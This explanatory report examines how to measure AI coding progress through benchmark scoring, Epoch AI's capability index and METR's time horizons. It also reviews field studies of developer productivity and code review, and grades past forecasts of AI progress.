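$$s=\min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\ln(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\ln(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

$J$ is the quantity to be improved, such as speed, $J_{\text{base}}$ is a simple baseline and $J_{\text{ref}}$ is an expert's result. A solution that fails the basic tests scores 0. If the expert doubled a program's speed, a model that also doubles it scores 1, one that makes it four times as fast scores 2, and one that makes it at least eight times as fast scores 3. With this score, the top ten models on ALE-Bench again fall into three groups.

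They also ran four models on 13 Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests measure a quantity. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied under pass/fail grading. On a task about optimising an investment portfolio, all three passed on every run, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, while the other two typically made it only 1.3 times as fast. The evidence for overall differences was weaker, because with three attempts per model on each task, graded scores separated only one of the three tied pairs, by a narrow margin.

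Most software repairs can't be given graded scores of this kind. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a quantity with a threshold, and Dong and colleagues found none in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified. A repair can still earn partial credit for each requirement it meets, as in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), where experienced engineers wrote 100 tasks about codebases they knew. Even with partial credit, the top two of seven models were statistically tied, although they did well on different tasks.

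Pass/fail grading doesn't always change the ranking of models much. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, the rank correlation between pass rate and average score is 0.90. One exception is GPT-6 Sol, which in one harness ranks eighth by pass rate and seventeenth by average score. Pass/fail grading loses the most information when nearly all the leading models pass, which is also when people are most likely to say a benchmark has been solved.

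### Steady growth produces a series of S-curves

Suppose, though, that every test is sound and that models master one after another. The logistic formula behind capability indices shows what this would imply about the speed of progress. In its simplest form, with a steepness of 1, a model of ability $\theta$ solves a share $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-b)})$ of a test of difficulty $b$. The table assumes that ability grows by two units every year.

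| Year | Ability | Test of difficulty 0 | Test of difficulty 4 | Test of difficulty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 4 | 98% | 50% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 6 | 99.8% | 88% | 12% |

Although ability grows at the same pace throughout, scores on the first test rise by 38 points in each of the first two years, then by 10 in the third and less than 2 in the fourth. From that test alone, progress would seem to stall in year 3, while from the second alone, almost nothing would seem to happen until year 2, followed by a leap. Scores on each test follow an S-shaped curve, and another test reaches 88% every two years as long as designers keep supplying harder ones.

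The same sequence could come from much slower growth. If the tests had difficulties of 0, 1 and 2, and ability grew by half a unit a year, models would still reach 88% on a new test every two years. Counting saturated benchmarks therefore shows that ability has risen (setting aside contamination and better harnesses), but doesn't show how fast unless the gaps in difficulty between them have been measured.

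Giving the same model both tests measures the gap in difficulty between them. In the table, the model that scores 88% on the first test scores 12% on the second. In the slower case, where the second test is only slightly harder, it would score 73%.

Real tests also differ in how steeply scores rise with ability. The curve is steep when all the tasks are about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. With the simple formula, Claude Opus 5.5's scores on the two latest versions of FrontierCode, 1.1 and 2.0, imply a gap in difficulty of 0.4 units, but Kimi K3's scores imply 1.3. The estimates differ because version 2.0 also has a steeper curve.

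This limits what can be inferred from the rapid rise in SWE-bench Pro scores. In the units of the formula, the best model gained 2.1 on SWE-bench Verified in about eighteen months and 2.6 on Pro in eight, nearly three times as fast. If Pro's curve were nearly three times as steep as Verified's, ability would have grown at the same pace in both periods. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) warn for this reason that several benchmarks saturating in quick succession can give a misleading impression of acceleration.

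### Which tasks become benchmarks

The gaps in difficulty between benchmarks depend partly on designers, who choose tasks with current models in mind. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, recommend that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark, and they consider one that starts at 80% already dead. They also describe a more extreme rule from Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, that questions should be so hard that models three times better than current ones would still score zero.

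A low starting score therefore largely reflects how the benchmark was designed. Neither Claude 2's score of 2% on the original SWE-bench nor a later score of 80% measures the share of a programmer's work that a model can do.

The starting score also affects how long a benchmark lasts. On a test with the simple logistic curve, models must gain 5.9 units of ability to go from 2% to 88%, but only 2.2 units to reach 88% from 45.5%, the best score when FrontierCode 2.0 appeared. At the same rate of progress, a test that started at 45.5% would last little more than a third as long as one that started at 2%. Benchmark lifetimes can therefore shorten without any acceleration in progress if designers release tests on which models already score higher.

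Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a reason not to make a test as hard as possible. In their model, a task separates the leading systems best when its difficulty is close to their ability, and a task that every system fails is as uninformative as one that every system passes. They also argue that suitable tasks become more expensive to write as systems improve, because fewer experts can write them. If so, designers may eventually fail to keep up, and new benchmarks could stop appearing while systems were still improving. Their model assumes this rising cost, although they support the assumption with data on the pay of expert evaluators.

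Benchmark designers also favour tasks with clear questions and verifiable answers. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so models may improve faster at the easily graded skills that benchmarks mostly test than at the rest of software work.

Researchers can add to this selection when they decide which benchmarks to study. Akhtar and colleagues took most of theirs from company reports and required each of those to appear in at least five reports. A test on which every model scored zero for years would give a company little to advertise, so it might never appear in five. The well-known benchmarks therefore probably overrepresent tests on which models improved quickly.

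### Epoch AI's common scale

Comparisons over time are difficult because companies keep changing the tests they report. Dong and colleagues looked at 57 reports that accompanied leading models and found that, in a typical report, only a third of the agent results could be compared with results for the same company's previous flagship model.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anthropic adapted for its own comparison of loss and ability, estimates the unknown differences in difficulty between benchmarks. Ho and colleagues, who describe the method, collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They fitted the logistic formula to all the scores at once, with a separate difficulty and steepness for each benchmark. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The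 fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

Only differences on such a scale have meaning, so Ho and colleagues set its zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. The first GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o has 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Ho and colleagues also fitted two connected lines to the abilities of the best models over time, and the break between the lines came in April 2024. Ability rose by 0.352 units per year before the break and 0.689 units per year after it, which is 1.95 times as fast.

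The evidence for this acceleration is suggestive but not conclusive. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They had also decided to count only a doubling as a detection, and the estimated speedup of 1.95 times falls just short. Two facts support a real acceleration: reasoning models arrived later that year, which fits the timing, and METR's data show a similar change at about the same time.

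More recent scores suggest that the faster pace lasted. On Epoch AI's published scale, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scored 16 points higher than GPT-5 (August 2025), a gain of about 15 points a year. The faster pace of 0.689 units a year converts to roughly 16 points a year if the scale's older anchor is the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures show no sign of a slowdown and little sign of further acceleration.

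The index reduces each model to one number, which describes some abilities poorly, including coding. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general ability implied, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Their benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so the acceleration of 2024 may not have been as large in software work.

Difficulty is also hardest to estimate for the newest tests. When every model scores near zero, the scores lie on the flat part of the curve, so we can't tell from them whether a test is slightly or far out of reach. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Forecasters most need to know the gap in difficulty between the current tests and the next ones, but that estimate is the least certain.

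Artificial Analysis added a similar scale, the Progress Index, in October 2026. Scores on different versions of its older Intelligence Index can't be compared because the tests change. IT之家 reports that the new index covers the main language models since November 2022 and draws on Epoch AI's method. In *AI Trends*, the company also uses it to track the price of a fixed level of ability. Agreement between the Progress Index and Epoch AI's index would only partly confirm either one, since both use much the same statistical model.

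### METR's scale of working time

METR measures difficulty without relying on the models' own scores. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by timing people who do it, and then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve, and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For a model with a two-hour horizon and $\beta=1$, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour one. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours, or that it can do every task a person finishes in that time.

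METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, it published Time Horizon 1.1, a new version with more long tasks, which gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024 (METR, 2026). The forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes the new pace as about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. A doubling time of 131 days gives sevenfold growth a year, and 89 days gives seventeenfold, so the estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting date.

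The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. With the new tasks, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The ratio between GPT-5's horizon and GPT-4's therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the GPT-4 version, although the models were the same. METR notes that the new doubling time is within the old estimate's margin of error. Both the old and new estimates show rapid growth, but the change is a reason not to treat any one doubling time as exact.

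Statistical choices have had a smaller effect on the trend. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake that had made its fit too dependent on a technical setting and inflated recent time horizons. The correction lowered some of them by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so if it applied only to the newest models at the end of a two-year trend, it would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days to about 93. However, METR warns that as models solve more of its tasks, its results become more sensitive to statistical choices.

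The time horizon can therefore saturate like any other benchmark. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks, and the estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, was already at least 16 hours. With $\beta=1$, a model with a 32-hour horizon would solve 67% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 64-hour horizon would solve 80%. On ten such tasks, the second model would solve on average only about 1.3 more, even though its horizon is twice as long. Adding longer tasks would solve this, but they are expensive because someone has to determine how long each would take a skilled person.

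Another set of tasks has the same problem. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The model solved nearly the whole set, and the resulting time-horizon estimate ranged from 8 minutes to an hour.

Epoch AI's index and METR's horizon seem to describe different kinds of progress, since one rises in a nearly straight line and the other grows exponentially. In fact they mostly agree. Ho and colleagues compared them for the models that appear in both, and found that a straight line from ability to the logarithm of the time horizon explained 85% of the variation. In their fit, for a model of ability $\theta$,

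$$\text{time horizon}=e^{3.69\,\theta-4.58}$$

so every additional 0.19 units of ability doubles the horizon. Ability growth of 0.352 units a year before April 2024 then means a doubling about every 6.4 months, and 0.689 units a year afterwards means one every 3.3 months, close to METR's own figures for the two periods. The overview *Epoch AI* gives a similar conversion, with about five index points for each doubling when the index was launched.

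The agreement is good evidence that neither trend comes only from one group's choice of tests. It can't show whether AI progress is linear or exponential, because that depends on the unit. On either scale, a change of pace is easier to interpret than the pace itself. A rise from one minute to two and a rise from eight hours to sixteen are each one doubling, or about five points on Epoch AI's index, but they could differ greatly in value to a software company.

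## Do higher coding scores mean more software gets built?

Field studies suggest that AI coding tools lead to more software, but the gain shrinks at each stage between writing code and releasing a product. In the largest of these studies, developers who adopted the tools made up to 180% more code changes but released only about 30% more software. The argument for continued progress is about software work, so it matters whether the rest of the gain will appear in later releases or never existed.

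### What coding benchmarks leave out

In a company, much of the work of building software happens before anyone has written a clear task description or after the code has passed its tests. Suppose a customer complains that exporting a report is slow. A developer has to find out which report the customer means, how fast the export needs to be, and whether other features rely on the slow code. A colleague then reviews the fix and may ask for changes. Later, someone has to keep the fix working as the rest of the program changes, and answer to the customer if the fix damages the report.

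SWE-bench covers part of this, because its tasks come from large existing projects. But the model gets one attempt and no reviewer comments. FrontierCode adds the maintainers' standards, though its tasks also end when the model submits its code.

Buyers can easily read too much into a score. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) imagines an engineering director who sees a score of 70% on SWE-bench Verified, concludes that the model can sort incoming bug reports, and reorganises a team around it. Sorting bug reports means deciding which ones are real and which matter most. SWE-bench doesn't test those decisions, because every task is a problem that programmers had already chosen to fix.

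### Would maintainers accept the code?

METR (2026) tested how much the missing review matters. It asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to judge 296 AI-written patches as they would judge any proposed change. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

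Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. On the adjusted figures, maintainers would have turned down about half of the patches that passed the tests.

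Some rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of tasks with an acceptable patch hardly changed, but many patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. A benchmark score can therefore rise for a while before maintainers accept more of the code.

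The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. The benchmark score rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. A human developer would usually get comments and revise the patch, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. But the maintainers normally require tests, and they agreed to overlook missing ones. The result is good evidence that a model scoring 60% in 2025 had not solved 60% of the issues to a maintainer's satisfaction, but it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

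### Trials with working developers

METR had already run a randomised trial of whether AI tools save time. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?*. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

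That result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that METR began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out no effect.

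METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

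A trial can miss a large time saving if developers hold back some tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, of which nine take two hours with or without AI and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer holds back the tenth task, the trial shows no saving. A participant in the original trial says in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he also held back tasks that seemed important or daunting to do without AI, so the 2025 result may have had a milder form of the same bias.

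Timing the work also became harder. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and some never finished the tasks they had to do without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and finds speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the context. Under assumptions that deliberately favour AI, the overall speedup is 20%. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials in which everyone does the same tasks.

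Developers report much larger gains. In METR's May survey (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents' median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. They also put the value of their work in March 2025 at 1.3 times what it would have been without AI, although METR measured a slowdown in its trial at about that time. METR asked different people a different question in the survey, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff, who knew that developers in the trial had misjudged their speed, gave lower answers than any other group.

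### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

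AI did not necessarily cause all of that increase. To separate its effect from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. They estimated that AI raised output by 46% at the April 2026 level of use. Two alternative methods gave increases of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though these methods tend to understate an effect that grows with use. AI probably raised output, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

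The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total number of pull requests. These changes don't fit the explanation that people gamed the public target, for example by splitting one change into several pull requests. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from zero. METR's 2025 trial, where AI slowed people down, also took place in mature projects. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

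The company did not have enough reviewers for the extra code. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from 19% to 84%. Because the total had tripled, people still commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but roughly nine times as many went through without any human review.

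Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same. Neither figure is a strong test of quality, because reviewers who don't read code closely will merge more of it, and developers reverse a change only after they notice a fault. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limit on AI spending. Its bill for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months.

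Review has become a constraint elsewhere too. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), a study of 718 firms, found that AI raised coding productivity but that only part of the gain carried through to software output. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. Where more code needs revision, the delay comes partly from code quality and not only from a shortage of reviewers. At the company He and colleagues studied, however, AI-written pull requests needed no more rounds of revision than others.

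In open-source projects, how often people review code depends on who contributes it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and a median of 8 percentage points fewer of those with such traces. The gap disappears when weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active accounts explain it. For accounts that operate fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

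### From written code to released software

More pull requests do not necessarily mean more products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through the stages from writing code to releasing software. Developers save their work in small units called commits, group these into pull requests, and eventually publish a numbered release of the software. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, then compared them 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

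| What they counted | Increase with autocomplete | Increase with agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Most developers who use agents also have autocomplete, so the effects accumulate. The table leaves out agents that work on their own. With them included, the total increase is about 180% for commits, 50% for projects and 30% for releases.

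These developers chose to adopt AI, perhaps because they were about to start a busy period. As a check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. They found that a paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%. Busy periods could therefore explain some, but not most, of the increase in commits. They are a bigger concern for releases, because the measured effect there is small.

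Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage, $X$, with human work, $H$. The two are poor substitutes for each other. If both equal 1 before AI, their fitted values give

$$Y=\left(0.75\,X^{-3}+0.25\,H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $Y$ is the output of the stage. Autocomplete multiplied the number of changed lines by 3.28. With the same amount of human work, the formula gives 1.54 for the next stage, an increase of 54%, and the measured increase in files was 51%. Applying the formula four more times gives 9% for releases, against a measured 10%.

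In the model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the output of the next stage by only 59% and releases by about 9%. Yet agents raised releases by 20%, so they must also help with some of the later work, such as preparing pull requests. If agents take over more of that work, the limit will rise. The model is simplified, and its two constants were fitted to a handful of points, so it is better for illustrating how a bottleneck works than for predicting future output.

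The number of apps has grown as well. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled over a similar period. Google's store recovered modestly after a long decline, and there was little change at SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

Demirer and colleagues found that total use of each month's new apps stayed flat or fell, measured by downloads, or by ratings on Apple's store, in the apps' first three months. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. But if the number of new apps doubled in that time, the number with at least ten ratings would still have grown by a third. Flat usage may mean that the extra apps are poor, or that people have limited time for apps and trouble finding new ones. The figures leave out software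 that companies write for their own use or sell directly to other businesses.

### What AI companies report about themselves

AI companies publish much more striking figures about their own work. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In October, thezvi reported that the amount of code was still growing exponentially.

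The share of code written by AI does not measure how much code gets written. Suppose Anthropic's engineers now write 20 units of code and Claude writes 80. If the engineers used to write 100 units, the total is unchanged. If they used to write 20, the total has grown fivefold. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions on GitHub in the United States, but that this had raised the output of code by only 3.6%.

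In September 2026 Anthropic added a measure closer to finished work, reporting that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. Nobody outside the company has checked the rating, and it does not measure whether the research went faster or produced better results.

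According to OpenAI figures reported by Help Net Security, a person had to step in during more than half of the successful agent runs on research tasks of four to eight hours. That figure covers only successful runs, so it doesn't show how often agents succeed. It also doesn't show how much time people saved, since a short correction and an hour of work would both count as stepping in.

### Are the missing gains late, or not there?

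Benchmark scores may overstate how useful the models are, which could explain these results. METR's maintainers rejected half the code that passed the tests, and firms in Chen and Stratton's study had to revise more code after adopting agents. The weak results in old repositories also support this explanation, because most companies depend on old code.

The other explanation is that the models are already useful enough, but companies need time to reorganise around them. At the company in He and colleagues' study, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and doubled only after nine months. Companies can also change how they handle code. thezvi reports that Anthropic replaced GitHub internally with its own system, Scion, which a small team built in five months, to cope with the scale of its coding.

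The studies disagree about what drives the growth over time. He et al. link it to accumulated use and could not isolate any effect of new models. Demirer et al. followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The tool's effect on their commits fell and then levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were current, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 arrived. Demirer et al. credit the better model, because steady learning would not produce a sudden rise. If they are right, better models should raise output further, but if accumulated use matters more, output could keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving.

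Data from 2027 should help distinguish between the explanations. If scores overstate usefulness, maintainers will still reject a large share of the newest models' patches that pass the tests, even after a round of comments, and companies that hire more reviewers will not release much more software. Faults in unreviewed code should also begin to cause outages and require repairs. If companies are merely slow to adapt, releases should keep rising among developers who adopted agents in 2025, and rise fastest where companies have reorganised review. The gap between commits and releases should also narrow.

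So far the evidence for a delay is somewhat stronger, because several studies find work piling up in review while the available measures of quality hold fairly steady. But those measures would miss damage that builds slowly, and no study comparable to METR's patch study yet uses models from 2026. Neither explanation accounts well for the flat use of new apps. If people have little time for more apps, faster review and better code will not increase their use.

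## What have forecasters predicted from these trends, and how did they do?

In 2025, forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, but they underestimated scores on several other tests and underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. Their forecasts for 2027 depend on a few assumptions that outsiders cannot yet check.

### A trillion-dollar model at 90%

In late 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated how much AI-written programs would improve if developers simply spent more on training. CSET estimated that raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million had lifted the pass rate from about 65% to about 75%. It extended the trend and projected about 80% for a billion-dollar model and 90% for a trillion-dollar one. On that projection, each tenfold increase in spending above $100 million would remove about a fifth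 of the remaining failures.

Record pass rates had already exceeded those numbers when CSET published them. CSET explained that users had found inventive ways to apply existing models. For example, letting a model run and correct its program adds nothing to the training budget. GPT-4o, which cost far less than a trillion dollars, scored above 90% on HumanEval in May 2024.

CSET's curve shows what spending alone would achieve if methods stayed the same. It predicted coding scores poorly because methods kept changing.

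### AI 2027 and its grades

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gave dated predictions so that readers could check them. It predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), so models gained 2.5 of the expected 13 points. Anthropic had reported 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 when the model made several attempts in parallel and kept one, and counting that result would shrink the miss to about five points. The best score without parallel attempts was still only 80.9% in February 2026.

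The forecasters graded the scenario as a whole by comparing the speed of real events with the speed they had predicted. At a pace of 50%, a year of the scenario takes two real years. They put the pace for 2025 at about 65%, averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them concerned computing capacity, and the forecasters did not want those to dominate.

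OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's prediction of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. How accurate the forecast of METR's time horizon was depends on which prediction is used. The length of task that AI models complete 80% of the time grew almost exactly as fast as in a central run of the authors' 2025 forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace shown in their published chart, which contained an error.

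In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, used 75%. The new grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025, so the increase does not necessarily mean that events had sped up.

An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 came true in September. That is true of OSWorld, a test of computer use, but not of SWE-bench Verified. The scenario's forecasters also disagreed about later events. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the timeline, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

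### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress by the end of the year. Most of the 421 respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI and the organisers graded the median forecasts.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
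|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
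| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five tests on which the median forecast was clearly too high. Some respondents expected the score to keep climbing quickly towards the benchmark's ceiling, which they put at about 90%. Epoch AI doubts that faulty tasks held the score down, because it estimates that only 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty. OpenAI's audit implies a noise ceiling of 83.6%, which is below both the median forecast and the *AI 2027* forecast. But Epoch AI also found that at least one model had solved 87% of the tasks, so the faults probably explain only part of the miss.

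Experts greatly underestimated progress on a harder coding test. A Forecasting Research Institute panel forecast a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult competition problems, but GPT-5.2 scored 33% in late 2025. According to Aigazine, a news site that describes the institute's chart, the experts had not expected 33% until 2030.

### Amodei's 90%

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. This was an industry insider's expectation, with no published model behind it.

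Amodei's six months ended in September 2025. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, eight months later. Amodei was right that the share would rise very quickly, at least at his own company, but his dates were too early even there. Other companies had less reason to adopt Claude so fast.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months, which fits Amodei's prediction reasonably well. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. Todd also faults his own forecast from March 2025, because the capabilities he expected by the end of 2026 arrived sooner.

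Anthropic made a larger prediction, and its deadline is near. The company expected "powerful AI", roughly a system that outperforms leading experts in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%.

### Forecasts of a plateau or a slowdown

Gary Marcus argued in a March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", that scaling laws were only observations and might soon stop holding. He gave no score or date, so his forecast can't be graded as precisely as the others. Read naturally, though, it was wrong about programming, where benchmark scores have kept rising since 2022.

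In early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that time horizons would grow more slowly from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so easily. By September 2026, Epoch AI's capability index was still rising at about the pace it had kept since 2024. The prediction has another year to come true, but METR's current tasks may be too easy to show whether it does.

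On 14 January 2026, the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra extended the trend since 2019, which gave a little less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised her median forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Less than two months after making her forecast, Cotra (2026) called it much too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours.

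That guess assumes that the recent trend will continue, rather than the long one. Over ten more months, a 12-hour time horizon would grow to about 130 hours if it doubled every 89 days, and to about 60 hours if it doubled every 131 days. Both of her forecasts are above the range METR can reliably measure, so it may never be clear how accurate they were. Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, which is better evidence that her first forecast was too low.

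### What the errors have in common

The forecasts only partly fit a pattern of underrating benchmark scores and overrating practical effects. Amodei's dates and the survey's forecast of public concern fit it. So does *AI 2027*'s forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research, since the speedup was behind schedule when its authors first graded the forecast. But the survey's revenue forecast was too low, and both forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high.

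Customers spent far more on AI in 2025 than a group of unusually optimistic forecasters had expected, which counts against the idea that AI always disappoints outside benchmarks. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, though, since companies may pay for tools before they get much out of them.

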